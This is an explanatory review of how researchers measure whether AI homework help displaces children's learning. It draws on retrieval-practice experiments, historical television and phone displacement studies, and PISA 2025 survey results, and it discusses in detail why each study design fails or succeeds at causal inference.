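# Measuring whether AI assistance displaces children's skill development

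## What displacement means and what it takes to measure it

Displacement is a loss of skill that occurs because a medium or tool replaces an activity that would have built the skill. Critics of television argued that viewing crowded out reading, and later critics said much the same about social media. The concern now extends to artificial intelligence. Children use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which will give a finished answer when asked. They also use homework assistants and AI tutors, which developers set up to teach, usually by giving hints and questions before answers. The question is whether children who do homework with AI end up able to do less alone.

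Displacement means that a child can do less than the same child would have been able to do by now without AI assistance. Nobody can directly observe what the child would have been able to do. Comparing the child's skills with what they were last year, or with those of classmates who avoid AI, does not settle whether displacement happened.

### Time, effort and falling scores

Arguments about children and AI often treat several claims as one, though they need different evidence. The oldest is time displacement, the claim that hours spent on a new medium replace hours once spent on something else, such as reading. Hurwitz, Bickham and colleagues (2020), in *Only So Many Hours in a Day*, trace this idea to the fixed number of hours in a day and list it alongside rival hypotheses. Children may swap one activity for another that serves the same purpose, such as comic books for cartoons, and lose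 little. Screens may fill only the hours when nothing else is on offer, as at weekends. Or busy children may do more of everything, including screen use.

In effort displacement, the child still does the task but uses the tool for the thinking that the task was meant to exercise. Psychologists call shifting part of a task onto an external aid cognitive offloading, and most of it is harmless, such as using a shopping list. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reserves the term "answer offloading" for handing over the very work that a task exists to build. Using a calculator in a physics lesson is ordinary offloading, but using one in a lesson on long division is answer offloading because it replaces the practice the lesson is meant to provide. A time diary would miss effort displacement because the child may spend the same forty minutes at the desk either way. Homework outsourcing, where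 the AI produces the assignment and the student skips the practice, displaces both time and effort.

Television researchers had already made a similar distinction. Their substitution hypothesis held that television takes time from other activities, and their inhibition hypothesis held that easy entertainment gives children a "mental laziness" that puts them off harder ones. *The Relation Between Television Viewing Time and Reading Achievement* (2021) tested both on a cohort of 2,223 children in Quebec. Children who watched more television at six read for pleasure slightly less often at eight, but the association was very small, and the researchers found no link to teachers' ratings of the children's reading at ten. So a medium can take some time from reading without a detectable loss of reading skill. The parallel with AI is imperfect, though, because a chatbot can do a child's reading comprehension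 exercise, whereas television could at most make the child reluctant to read.

A fall in scores after an AI tool arrives does not by itself show that the tool caused it. American students' performance was already declining before AI, as Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) note in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (K-12 is the American term for kindergarten to the end of secondary school). Displacement could also occur while scores rise. If better teaching adds five points and a new tool takes away two, the average still rises by three.

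### Performance and learning

A pupil who hands in better essays with a chatbot may or may not have become a better writer. Cognitive psychologists have distinguished learning from performance for decades. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define learning as a relatively permanent change in knowledge or behaviour that survives a gap in practice and carries over to new situations. Performance is what an observer can measure during or right after practice.

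Performance during practice and lasting learning can move in opposite directions. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork review, people learned to track a moving target with a joystick, some with another person physically guiding them and some without. The guided group did better in training and on the first tests. Six weeks later the unguided group was ahead, and the guided group had retained no more than people who had only watched. Similarly, children who practised tossing beanbags from two and four feet later hit a target three feet away more accurately than children who had practised only at three feet.

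Part of the reason is that recalling a fact makes it easier to recall again. Psychologists call doing this deliberately retrieval practice. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 120 undergraduates studied two short passages, then reread one and wrote down what they could remember of the other, with no feedback. After five minutes, recall was better for the reread passage (81% against 75%). After a week, it was better for the passage they had practiced recalling (56% against 42%). In a second experiment, one group read a passage about fourteen times over four study periods, while another read it three or four times and then took three recall tests. After a week, the first group remembered 40% and the second 61%.

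The effect holds for children too, though the evidence is thinner. Ritchie, Della Sala and McIntosh (2013), in *Retrieval Practice, with or without Mind Mapping, Boosts Fact Learning*, gave fact sheets about unfamiliar countries to Edinburgh pupils aged 8 to 12. Half made notes with the sheet in view, and half turned it over and made notes from memory. In the larger of two experiments, the children who worked from memory recalled 62% of the facts a week later, compared with 54% for the other group. After five weeks, the figures were about 53% and 45%. In the smaller experiment, the advantage appeared only after the researchers adjusted for how many facts each child had noted down. Karpicke, Blunt and Smith (2016), in *Retrieval-Based Learning*, found the same pattern with word lists in 88 children with a mean age of ten.

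*Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026) pooled school studies of practice tests. In studies that compared separate groups of pupils, the average gain for primary and secondary pupils was 0.22 standard deviations (SD). The SD is the usual spread of scores in a group, and it lets researchers compare tests marked on different scales. If pupils average 60 on a test and about two-thirds of them score between 50 and 70, one SD is 10 points, so 0.22 SD is about two points. The confidence interval, roughly the range of true effects that fit the data, ran from 0.09 to 0.34. Results varied widely between studies, and practice tests seemed to help less when the material was complex.

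Soderstrom and Bjork point out that difficulty helps only when the learner can overcome it, and a child who cannot begin an algebra problem has nothing to retrieve. This research therefore gives much more reason to fear a chatbot that recalls and reasons for a child who could have managed alone than one that helps a stuck child continue. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) treats this as the key distinction, more important than whether people rely on AI at all.

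Studies of AI in education often measure students' performance on a task rather than what they learn from it. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, point to a pooled analysis of 69 studies, which was meant to measure "student learning" and reported a gain of 0.7 SD in academic performance. They think this gain probably reflects immediate success on the task and call for tests of retention and of transfer to new problems.

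Better assisted performance (how well a child does with the tool) does not always lead to better unassisted performance (how well the same child does without it). In a Turkish experiment that *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites, teenagers with a chatbot did 48% better than the control group in mathematics practice but 17% worse on the exam without it. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that university students randomly given earlier access to AI help with proofs had higher homework scores, but did not score significantly differently from other students on the exam that followed without AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), however, university students who had studied with AI scored higher on a later test and were still ahead after a week. Some of them had broken the rules of the first test, but excluding them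 still left an advantage of 0.15 to 0.27 SD, depending on how the researchers identified the rule-breakers.

Asking learners whether AI has weakened their skills is a poor substitute for measuring those skills. In *Skills for an AI world*, a UNICEF article, Duncan and Vosloo (2026) quote a teenager from Mexico who says AI makes research much faster but "does worsen my research skills". The teenager may be right, but learners can misjudge their own learning. In Roediger and Karpicke's second experiment, the students who only reread the passage were the most confident that they would remember it, but they remembered the least.

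### Two classes, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much a study's result can depend on the outcome it measures. Two classes of eleven-year-olds spend four weeks on fractions. Both averaged 55 out of 100 on a test beforehand, with a standard deviation of 10 points among pupils. Class A uses a chatbot for homework and Class B does not.

| Outcome | Class A (chatbot) | Class B (no chatbot) | Difference |
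|---|---|---|---|
| Homework score, Class A using the chatbot | 82 | 70 | A ahead by 1.2 SD |
| Test without AI on the last day | 70 | 70 | None |
| Test without AI a month later | 61 | 66 | A behind by 0.5 SD |

Head teachers could all read their results correctly and still disagree about chatbots, depending on which results they saw. One who saw only homework scores would want chatbots in every class, one who saw the last-day test would decide they make no difference, and one who saw a test a month later would want them removed. Homework scores don't show what a child can do alone, though someone who expects children always to have a chatbot could argue that those scores are the ones that count.

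Class A improved from 55 to 61, so comparing only its scores before and after would make the chatbot look fine. The displacement, if that is what it is, consists of the five points the class did not gain.

### What would have happened otherwise

The five points count as displacement only if Class A would have scored 66 without the chatbot. That unobserved score is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same children without the medium or tool. Class B's score is used to estimate it, but the estimate may be poor.

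One danger is selection, where children who use a tool already differed from those who do not. A school might, for example, have given the chatbot to Class A because that class was struggling. Another is reverse causation, where the outcome drives the use. A pupil who cannot do fractions turns to the chatbot for help, and a survey then finds that heavy users are bad at fractions. *Academic Achievement and Children's Television Use*, an encyclopedia article, says that inferring cause from a survey requires the link to persist after researchers control statistically for as many other variables as possible, and the supposed cause to come before the effect. Even a survey that meets both conditions cannot control for variables it did not measure.

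A randomised trial avoids most of this by assigning people, classes or schools to a treatment by chance, so that the groups differ only by luck and by the treatment. A lottery might decide which 30 of 60 schools get a chatbot. Trials need many classes or schools because two classes can differ a lot by luck, for example if one has a better teacher. Random assignment also decides only who is offered the treatment. If a school offers a tool to 100 pupils and the 40 who use it each lose five points, the average loss across all 100 is two points. Researchers call this the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered something, whether or not people use it.

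When researchers cannot randomise, they look for a natural experiment, an outside event that can take the place of random assignment. Economists did this with the dates on which television reached different American cities. Researchers often pair natural experiments with difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in a group that got something with the change in a group that did not. If Class A in the fractions example had started at 50 instead of 55, both classes would have gained 11 points by the final test, Class A from 50 to 61 and Class B from 55 to 66. The difference between the two changes would be zero, so the chatbot would have caused no loss, and the five-point gap would have been there from the start. The method relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both groups would have changed by the same amount if neither had been treated. A new mathematics teacher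 for Class B halfway through would break this assumption and make the estimate unreliable.

### Why children may differ from adults

Few studies of AI in education have strong designs, and fewer still involve young children. Fesler and colleagues reviewed 818 papers collected up to October 2025 and judged that 20 offered strong causal evidence. Fourteen of those studied students, seven in universities and seven in high schools, and none studied primary-school pupils.

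Results from adults may not apply to children. An adult who uses a calculator is offloading arithmetic learned long ago, and *Brainrot* (2026), a position paper on AI and the loss of skills, accepts that this does adults little or no harm. A seven-year-old has not yet learned that arithmetic. The Next Web's *Never-skilling*, an article about adult programmers, distinguishes deskilling, where an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, where a novice never becomes good. Brookings' *Is it time to measure cognitive stunting?* (2026) applies the harsher phrase in its title to children who rely on AI before they have learned to write or analyse. These terms describe a worry, and Brookings is asking for measures that could show whether it is justified.

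Beginners also have more to gain from help. Fesler and colleagues point to the expertise reversal effect, in which support that works for novices, such as worked examples, can hold back more advanced learners. A well-designed AI tutor might therefore help a ten-year-old learning fractions for the first time more than it helps a student reviewing them.

The case for special concern about children rests more on how school subjects build on one another. A pupil who never grasped fractions needs them again in algebra. *Economics of Skill Formation under Generative AI* presents a mathematical model of this, with no data behind it. In the model, a child whose effort is replaced by AI builds less discipline now, and the missing knowledge then holds back all the learning that depends on it. Under typical settings the second effect is larger. Teachers do reteach fractions, and only measurement can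 show how far that stops the gap from spreading.

Skill displacement is harder to measure in children than in adults. A programmer who has lost a skill can be compared with their own performance two years earlier, but children get better at most things as they grow, with or without a chatbot, so a child's past performance is a poor baseline. And if skipping practice in fractions mainly hurts a child's algebra the following year, even a test one month later would miss most of the harm.

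## Time records: what children gave up for television and phones

Researchers can measure time displacement in minutes if they know how a child spent time after a new medium arrived and how the child would have spent it without the medium, but both are harder to find out than they seem.

### Keeping the record

A time diary gives the most detail. In the Boston and Mexico City study by Hurwitz and colleagues, parents used a phone app to fill in a 24-hour grid of quarter-hours, marking when their child was doing things such as sleeping, reading, playing or using media. They could mark several activities at once, which matters because small children often play in front of a running television. Each family got four requests to fill in the grid over two weeks, two of them at weekends.

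A diary covers a day that has just happened, so it relies less on memory than a question about a "typical" day does. But keeping one takes effort, and many families give up. Of the 327 families that joined the study, 198 completed at least one usable diary. The completion rate was 71% in Mexico City and 48% in Boston, so the families who stayed may differ from those who dropped out.

Because the hours in a day are fixed, time diaries will show some negative correlation between screen time and other activities unless the activities overlap, even if screens aren't the cause. If a child plays less and watches more because a best friend moved away, the diary will look as if screen time displaced play. In Boston, children who spent more time on media played less, but in Mexico City they played more. Hurwitz and colleagues also describe two earlier analyses of different parts of the same set of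 American diaries. One linked television to slightly less reading, and the other found no link.

Most large surveys ask people how many hours they spend on a device instead of having them keep a diary. In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of discrepancies between logged and self-reported digital media use*, Parry, Davidson, Sewall and colleagues (2021) pooled studies, mostly of adults and university students, that compared such answers with device logs. The correlation was only 0.38, so the answers accounted for about a seventh of the variation in logged use. Parents are little better at estimating their children's use. In *Young Children's Use of Smartphones and Tablets*, Radesky, Weeks, Ball and colleagues (2020) checked parents' estimates for three- to five-year-olds against device data. About a third of the parents guessed too low and another third too high.

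These errors may not be random. Random errors would mostly hide real links, but a parent worried about a child's poor reading could easily overestimate that child's screen time, which would make screens appear linked to poor reading even if they aren't.

With device logs, researchers don't have to guess how long a device was used, but they can't tell from the logs who was using a shared tablet or what a child would otherwise have been doing. The logged minutes also cover different activities. The American Academy of Pediatrics points out that "screen time" used to mean mostly television, but children now also do homework and talk to friends on screens.

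### What television took

In the winter of 1950–51, television had only recently reached the Boston area, so families with and without a set lived side by side. The psychologist Eleanor Maccoby interviewed 332 mothers in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about their 622 children, and published the results as *Television: Its Impact on School Children* (1951). Schramm, Lyle and Parker (1961) summarise her figures in *Television in the Lives of Our Children*. Children with a set at home watched for about two and a half hours on weekdays. They spent an hour and a half more per day on all mass media than children without a set, so roughly an hour of their viewing had replaced radio, films and reading. They also gave up about an hour and a half of active play and went to bed 25 minutes later on weekdays.

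Maccoby then compared teenagers with and without television, matched for age, sex and social background. On weekdays, 54% of those with television did no homework, compared with 43% of those without. On Sundays, the figures were 92% and 69%.

These gaps are large, but two things probably inflated them. Television was new, and Schramm and colleagues found that children watch most in the first months after a set arrives. Families who bought early may also have cared less about homework to begin with, and matching on social background would not remove that difference. Another flaw narrowed the gaps, because children without a set were already watching half an hour a day at other people's houses.

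Schramm and colleagues wanted a cleaner comparison, between a whole town with television and a whole town without, but could not find one in the United States. Even in isolated towns where fewer than a fifth of homes had television, more than three-quarters of the children watched it regularly, at a friend's house or through a snowy signal leaking from the cable. So in 1959 the researchers went to western Canada and studied two towns of about 5,000 people each, which they called Radiotown and Teletown. Among first-graders, the time spent watching television nearly equaled the time lost from other activities.

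| First-graders' day | Teletown compared with Radiotown |
|---|---|
| Television | 100 minutes more |
| Radio | 35 minutes less |
| Play | 33 minutes less |
| Comic books and films | about 20 minutes less |
| Bedtime | 13 minutes later |

Older children in Teletown watched more television (nearly three hours a day in sixth grade) but did only about 15 minutes less homework than their counterparts in Radiotown. Most of their viewing time replaced radio, films and comics.

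*Does Television Rot Your Brain?* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006), an economics paper on television and test scores, describes the first-graders as losing 20 minutes of "reading and watching movies", but the reading they lost was comic books. Sixth- and tenth-graders read almost the same number of books in both towns, 3.1 a month in Radiotown and 2.9 in Teletown. The lost comic reading still matters if comics are useful practice for weak readers, but it is not the loss that critics of television had in mind.

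With only one town with television and one without, the comparison mixes the effects of television with those of any other difference between the towns. For instance, 45% of sixth-graders in Teletown read a newspaper daily, against 34% in the town without television. Schramm and colleagues suspected this was because Teletown was closer to a big city and its papers.

### Which activities give way

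For *Television and the Child* (1958), Himmelweit, Oppenheim and Vince tested 4,500 children in London, Portsmouth, Sunderland and Bristol in 1955, when less than half the population had regular access to television. They paired each child who had a set with one who didn't, matching them on age, sex, intelligence, social class and, where possible, classroom. That left 1,854 children aged 10–11 and 13–14, who kept a diary at school for a week without being told that the study was about television.

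The researchers still did not trust their own matching, so they questioned 2,200 children in Norwich shortly before a transmitter opened there, when almost no family had a set. A year later they went back and compared new viewers with children still without a set. In the main survey, viewers went to Sunday school less often than the non-viewers they were matched with. But in Norwich, the families who later bought a set were sending their children less often even before they bought it.

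Viewers in the main survey watched for 11 to 13 hours a week. They nearly gave up radio, and the younger ones went to the cinema less. They went to bed no more than 20 minutes later on average. Viewers and non-viewers spent about the same amount of time on homework, unlike in Maccoby's sample. One possible reason is that British television then went off the air between six and half past seven in the evening. Himmelweit and colleagues warned that the result might not hold once broadcasters filled that gap.

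They explained the pattern mainly by what they called functional similarity, meaning that a new medium displaces whatever served the same purpose less well. Ten-year-olds went to the cinema for stories, which television also supplied, so they went less often. Fourteen-year-olds also went to meet friends away from their parents, and teenage cinema-going dipped only briefly. Children gave up loosely organised time, such as hanging about with other children, more readily than sport or hobbies. They kept listening to the radio, but for sports commentary and music, and watched plays on television instead.

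Children read fewer books after their family got a television, and the drop was sharpest among those of average ability. Yet children whose families had owned a television for several years read as many books as those without one. Himmelweit and colleagues concluded that book reading recovers, partly because television serials led children to read the novels they were based on. The evidence for recovery is weaker than the evidence for the drop, because it comes from comparing recent viewers with long-term viewers, who were different children from different families.

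### Following the same children

A panel study avoids that problem by questioning the same children repeatedly, so that each child's later habits can be compared with their earlier ones. South Africa offered an unusual chance to do this because it had no television until 1976. *Television viewing and personality needs of South African adolescents*, by van Vuuren, de Beer and du Toit, describes a panel of 1,924 pupils whom researchers questioned every year from 1974 to 1978, so the first two rounds came before the first broadcasts. After television arrived, over a fifth of one group of pupils in Standard 8, about fifteen years old, watched for more than four hours on school days, when the whole evening's broadcasting lasted about five hours.

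Mutz, Roberts and van Vuuren (1993), in *Reconsidering the Displacement Hypothesis*, used South African panel data to study how television changed children's use of time. They argued that more viewing pushed out other activities, but that those activities did not automatically return when viewing later fell. If that is right, a medium may have displaced reading even if a study takes it away from children and their reading does not recover.

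In *Longitudinal Effects of Television on Children's Leisure-Time Reading*, Koolstra and van der Voort (1996) followed about a thousand Dutch primary-school children for three years to find out how television might reduce reading. Heavier viewing predicted less book reading later, even after they adjusted for how much the children read at the start. The data supported two explanations. Children who watched more came to like books less, and they became less able to concentrate on reading. Both explanations fit the inhibition hypothesis better than substitution, since neither depends on a shortage of time.

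In *Buitenschools mediagebruik als voorspeller van technisch en begrijpend lezen* (out-of-school media use as a predictor of decoding and comprehension), the same group, Koolstra, van der Voort and Vooijs, studied about 500 children in each of two school years, roughly ages seven to eight and nine to ten. After they controlled for intelligence, sex and social background, children who read more at home decoded words better in both years, and the older ones also understood texts better. Comics counted as well as books, so the loss of comics reading in Teletown seems a little less trivial. These are correlations, and good readers read more because they find it easy.

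Panel data also contain measurement error, but repeated measurements help reveal it. *Television, Reading, and Reading Achievement* reappraises data from a three-year panel that at first showed the familiar strong negative correlation between television viewing and reading achievement. The researchers then separated real change from measurement error and accounted for how stable each child's habits and scores were from year to year. The correlation became weaker and more ambiguous with each adjustment. Much of it probably came from lasting differences between children, and there was little evidence that watching more television made a child read worse.

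### Phones and the long fall in reading

Researchers had no comparison town without phones, as Radiotown had been for television, because phones spread across whole countries within a few years. Most of the evidence comes from long national data series.

The longest record for American teenagers comes from a yearly school survey. Twenge, Martin and Spitzberg (2019), in *Trends in U.S. Adolescents' Media Use, 1976–2016*, used it to track pupils in eighth, tenth and twelfth grade, roughly ages 13 to 18. In the late 1970s, about 60% of twelfth-graders read a book or magazine almost every day. By 2016, 16% did. Between 2006 and 2016, twelfth-graders' online leisure time doubled from about one hour a day to two. Twenge and colleagues interpret these trends as digital media displacing print.

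In *The decline in reading for pleasure over 20 years of the American Time Use Survey*, Bone, Bu, Sonke and colleagues (2025) used a better instrument, diaries of the previous day from more than 236,000 people. The share who read for pleasure on a given day fell from 28% in 2004 to 16% in 2023. But the survey covers only people aged 15 and over, so it has no diaries from children at the age when they learn to read. Its closest measure is the share of respondents who read with a child that day, which stayed at about 2%.

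Falling reading alongside rising phone use does not show that one replaced the other. Teenagers' reading was already declining well before the first iPhone in 2007, and reading in the Netherlands fell earlier still. *The Decline of Reading* (Knulst and Kraaykamp, 1997) used seven national surveys of the whole population and found that time spent reading roughly halved between 1955 and 1995, with the steepest fall by 1975, while television was spreading. Phones may have sped up a decline that something else began, or mostly replaced time spent on television. National averages cannot distinguish between these possibilities because they do not show whether the people who took up phones were the ones who stopped reading.

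Studies of individual children give less support to the idea that screens simply replace other activities. *How Young Children Spend Their Time Television and Other Activities* reports that young children watched less entertainment television as they spent more time on educational activities, social contact and video games, but that time spent on play and television rose together. *Screen media activity does not displace other recreational activities*, a study of American 9- and 10-year-olds, found no sign that children with more recreational screen time were dropping sport, music or art. However, it observed children at only one point in time and recorded only which activities they took part in, so a child who cut piano practice from an hour to ten minutes would still count as playing the piano.

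### When the homework is still in the diary

All of these studies assume that a minute of reading or homework is worth about the same before and after the new medium arrives. That was reasonable for television, but the assumption fails when AI does some of the work a child would otherwise have done.

Suppose a child does 40 minutes of fractions homework and gains one unit of skill per minute. If television takes 15 of those minutes, as in Teletown, the child gains 25 units. If a chatbot supplies half the steps, the child might still spend all 40 minutes on homework but gain half as much per minute, for a total of 20 units. A time diary would show a loss only in the television case, although the child learned less with the chatbot.

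A drop in homework time is also hard to interpret. If it follows pupils getting a chatbot, they may be skipping practice or spending less time stuck. If a child spends the saved time on a game, a time diary will make it look as if the game displaced homework, when the chatbot freed the time.

The functional similarity principle predicts that children will give up an activity when something else serves the same purpose better. A pupil who wants to finish a fractions worksheet by six is therefore more likely to replace working the problems with a chatbot's answers than a pupil who wants to understand fractions. To detect this, researchers would need a record of what the child typed and what the chatbot returned, along with a test of what the child can do without it.

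## Score trends and surveys that link use to test results

The cheapest ways to look for displacement use scores from tests that children take without help. A trend study checks whether scores fell in the years when a medium spread. A survey asks children how much they use the medium and compares the scores of heavy users, light users and non-users. Both measure skill, which a time diary does not, but neither gives a good estimate of how the same children would have scored without the medium. A trend study compares today's children with earlier children who grew up in different conditions. In a survey, heavy users may differ from other children in ways that affect their scores, or children's skill may affect how much they use the medium.

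### Television and the SAT

Many American universities use the SAT, a test scored from 200 to 800 in each subject, in admissions. Between 1963 and 1977, its average verbal score fell from 478 to 429 and its average mathematics score fell from 502 to 470. The pupils who took it in 1977 were among the first to have had television from birth, and Gentzkow and Shapiro recount that television became a popular explanation for the verbal decline.

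The College Board, which owns the SAT, appointed a panel to investigate. Its report, *On Further Examination* (1977), attributed most of the fall up to about 1970 to a change in who took the test. More pupils were applying to university, including many from groups with lower average scores. An average can fall this way without any child doing worse. If 50 pupils who average 420 join 100 who average 500, the average drops to about 473.

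After 1970 the change in test-takers explained much less of the fall, and the panel suspected television, lower school standards, changes in family life and the political turmoil of the Vietnam years. It could not determine how much each had contributed, because all had changed over the same period in the same country.

### What the television surveys found

Surveys have an advantage over score trends because they compare children in the same year. In *The Impact of Leisure-Time Television on School Learning* (1982), Williams, Haertel, Haertel and Walberg pooled 23 studies of television viewing and school achievement. The average correlation was −0.05, so viewing accounted for about a quarter of 1% of the variation in achievement (the square of the correlation).

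Achievement rose slightly with television viewing up to about ten hours a week, then fell until about 35 to 40 hours, where it levelled off. This curve compares different children, so it does not show that ten hours is the best amount for any one child. Children who watched a little may have had parents who owned a television and limited its use. Such parents probably also helped with schoolwork, and another child would not gain that help just by cutting viewing from 30 hours to ten.

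Researchers try to remove such differences with statistical controls, but the result can depend heavily on which controls they choose. Gentzkow and Shapiro showed this using a 1965 survey of American pupils aged 11, 14 and 17. Pupils from families with more household goods, a sign of wealth, tended to watch more television and score higher. For most family background characteristics, such as parents' education, the groups who watched more scored lower. More television was associated with lower scores when Gentzkow and Shapiro controlled for wealth but not family background, and with higher scores when they controlled for background but not wealth. Both results were statistically significant.

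Comparing the same child at different times removes the influence of anything that stays constant, such as the parents' education or how easily the child learned to read. In *Does Watching Television Rot Your Mind?* (2006), Zavodny used surveys that repeatedly tested the same teenagers to see whether they scored lower than usual in years when they watched more television than usual. Teenagers who watched more television had lower scores than those who watched less, but the negative link disappeared when Zavodny compared teenagers with themselves.

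This is good evidence that much of the link came from lasting differences between children, as the three-year reading panel in the previous section also suggested. It is weaker evidence that television did no harm. If the harm builds up over a whole childhood, an extra hour a day between the ages of 14 and 16 may hardly show in test scores. Errors in teenagers' reports of their viewing also do more to hide a real link when comparing changes, because they make up a larger share of a small year-to-year change than of total viewing.

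### Social media and the specification curve

Researchers who study social media face the same problem as those who studied television, because a large survey allows thousands of reasonable analyses and a researcher might report only one. A specification curve shows the results of all of them. The researcher first lists the defensible options for each choice, such as how to measure the outcome, how to measure use of the medium and which controls to include. Three outcomes, four measures of use and five sets of controls give 60 possible analyses, or specifications. The researcher runs them all, sorts the results from most negative to most positive and plots them as a curve, marking which choices produced each result. Repeating this on data altered to contain no real link between use and the outcome shows whether chance alone could have produced the curve.

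Orben and Przybylski (2019), in *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, analyzed three large surveys of American and British adolescents, with more than 350,000 participants in total. The typical association between technology use and well-being was negative but tiny, and technology use accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. Regularly eating potatoes had an almost equally negative association with well-being.

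Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and their colleagues objected to the choices behind the curve. It averaged television, games and social media, which may have different effects, and pooled girls with boys. Social media might also affect some of the controls, such as how well teenagers got on with their parents, in which case controlling for them would remove part of the effect. Twenge, Haidt, Lozano and Cummins (2022) ran their own curve on the same kind of data, in *Specification curve analysis shows that social media use is linked to poor mental health, especially among girls*. For girls' social media use, the typical association with mental health was between about −0.1 and −0.25. An association of −0.2 accounts for about 4% of the variation, ten times Orben and Przybylski's upper figure.

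A specification curve makes an analyst's choices visible, but someone still has to decide which choices to include. It also can't correct an error that every specification shares. If no survey recorded how the teenagers were doing before they had phones, none of the 60 analyses can adjust for it.

Both sides of the debate over social media measured well-being and mental health, mostly by asking teenagers how they felt. Neither measured literacy, so the size of the association with well-being does not show whether social media damages reading skill.

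More recent work has measured cognitive skills directly. The Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development study follows thousands of American children from the age of nine or ten. *Social Media Use Trajectories and Cognitive Performance in Adolescents* (Nagata, Wong and colleagues, 2025) used its data to group more than 6,500 children by how their social media use changed up to about age 13. Roughly 58% used little or no social media throughout, 37% rose to about an hour a day, and 6% rose to three hours or more. On reading and memory tests with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the middle group scored one or two points lower than the first group, and the heaviest users scored up to four or five points lower.

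The differences follow the order that displacement would predict, but children who find reading hard may be more drawn to social media. The study measured use and scores over the same few years, so it cannot easily establish which came first. It also relied on the children's own reports of their use. The reading test asked them to read words aloud, so it might miss a loss in the ability to follow a long text.

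### How many children use chatbots

Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has asked teenagers about AI and schoolwork in several surveys. Digital Watch's *AI use among students surges as chatbots reshape schoolwork* reports that 13% used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26% did in 2024. By autumn 2025, 54% used chatbots for schoolwork, according to a survey of 1,458 teenagers and their parents that Angelo (2026) also describes in *More than half of teens are using AI for schoolwork*. The rise from 26% to 54% probably overstates the growth, because the earlier figures covered only ChatGPT and the latest covers any chatbot.

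The largest source on older children is the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs every few years. In 2025 it tested more than 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies, with science as the main subject. PISA is useful for studying displacement because pupils take the science test without a chatbot. The 2025 round was the first since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and it asked pupils how often they used chatbots for four purposes.

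*Student school life and beyond*, the chapter of the OECD's results that covers AI, reports how often pupils used AI for four purposes. The most common was the vaguest, "to help me learn", followed by preliminary research on a new topic, drafting text for written assignments, and summarising assigned reading. On average across OECD countries, only 14% of pupils said they never or almost never used AI for any of the four. According to the OECD, 46% use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. About one in five pupils used AI for schoolwork almost daily.

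AI use varies widely between countries. Almost 40% of pupils in Japan were non-users, compared with only 4% in Viet Nam, according to *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns*, a Bloomberg report in The Star. In Viet Nam, 52% had AI draft their written work at least once a week, according to Schleicher's commentary on the results, *Insights and Interpretations* (2026).

Pew surveyed teenagers aged 13 and older, and PISA's pupils were about 15, so neither survey covers the primary-school years, when children learn to read and do arithmetic.

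### Users and non-users in PISA 2025

Pupils who never or almost never had AI draft their written assignments scored 509 in science, while those who had it do so every day or almost every day scored 481. The Star reports that these averages already account for socio-economic status. The 28-point gap is a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* estimates that 15-year-olds gain about 20 points in a school year, so the gap equals nearly a year and a half of schooling. Across drafting, summarising and research, pupils who didn't use AI outscored those who did by about 20 points on average.

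The gap varies from place to place. According to Schleicher, pupils who used AI weekly or daily to draft their work scored 36 points lower in New Zealand and 29 points lower in Canada, but 24 points higher in Thailand and 21 points higher in Macao. Pupils in all four places can use much the same chatbots, so these differences probably have more to do with which pupils use them and how.

Family background probably doesn't explain the gap. The OECD found that pupils who don't use AI for schoolwork tend to come from poorer families, and frequent users from richer ones. If this is also true of using AI for drafting, adjusting for background would widen the gap, because non-users score higher despite having fewer advantages.

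Earlier attainment is a more likely explanation, but PISA does not measure it. Schleicher accepts that struggling pupils may rely on AI more, which would be reverse causation.

The results suggest that something like this accounts for much of the gap. For summarising and research, pupils who used AI twice a year or less scored lower than both non-users and pupils who used it between once a month and twice a week. Summarising one or two texts a year with a chatbot cannot reduce a pupil's skills much, so the rare users must have been weaker for other reasons or have answered the questions differently. The same could be true of the daily users.

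The size of the gap also makes it unlikely that AI caused all of it. Most pupils took the test about two and a half years after chatbots became widely available, and a typical pupil gains about 50 points in that time. If drafting with AI had caused the whole gap, daily users would have missed more than half of the science they would normally have learned over that period, even though much science teaching does not involve written assignments.

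The subject tested, science, is another reason for doubt. If a chatbot writes a pupil's essays, the pupil's writing should suffer first, and PISA does not test writing. Writing about science helps pupils understand it, so some effect on science scores is plausible. But science scores would also be lower if the pupils who use chatbots for drafting every day were weaker in general.

The OECD warns against reading the results as proof of harm, saying they may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". A commentator in Science Media Centre Spain's *Interpreting the results of the PISA 2025 report* adds that neither the type of question nor the method can establish cause and effect. Frequent drafting with AI could still have lowered pupils' scores by several points, but PISA could not separate that loss from the rest of the 28-point gap.

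### When pupils use AI "to help me learn"

Among pupils who used AI "to help me learn", weekly users scored about the same as non-users after adjustment for socio-economic status. Pupils who used it almost every day scored lower, as did those who used it twice a month or less. The Star reports that weekly users outscored every other group, including non-users, but the OECD's chapter describes weekly users and non-users as level.

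This could mean that pupils learn more by asking for explanations than by asking for finished text, which would fit the idea of effort displacement. However, pupils chose the label "to help me learn" themselves, and it could describe anything from checking a definition to copying an answer. Pupils who describe their AI use as learning may also be keener on learning. The OECD found that pupils who used AI for this purpose daily or weekly were more likely than others to say they sought help when they needed it.

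In its press release, the OECD (2026) reported that frequent AI users tended to score higher if their schools taught them to judge the quality of AI-generated information. The Star puts the difference at 13 points among daily users. But richer pupils were more likely to report these lessons. After accounting for the background of pupils and their schools, the OECD found no association on average between assessing AI output in class and science scores. The lessons may still be worth having, but PISA does not show that they raise scores.

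### The television curve and the AI curve

*Students are using AI in school and test scores are down* (Hong, 2026) describes the better scores of moderate AI users as a possible "Goldilocks effect". The television surveys found a similar pattern more than forty years earlier, and PISA 2025 found one for pupils' leisure use of phones and other devices at school.

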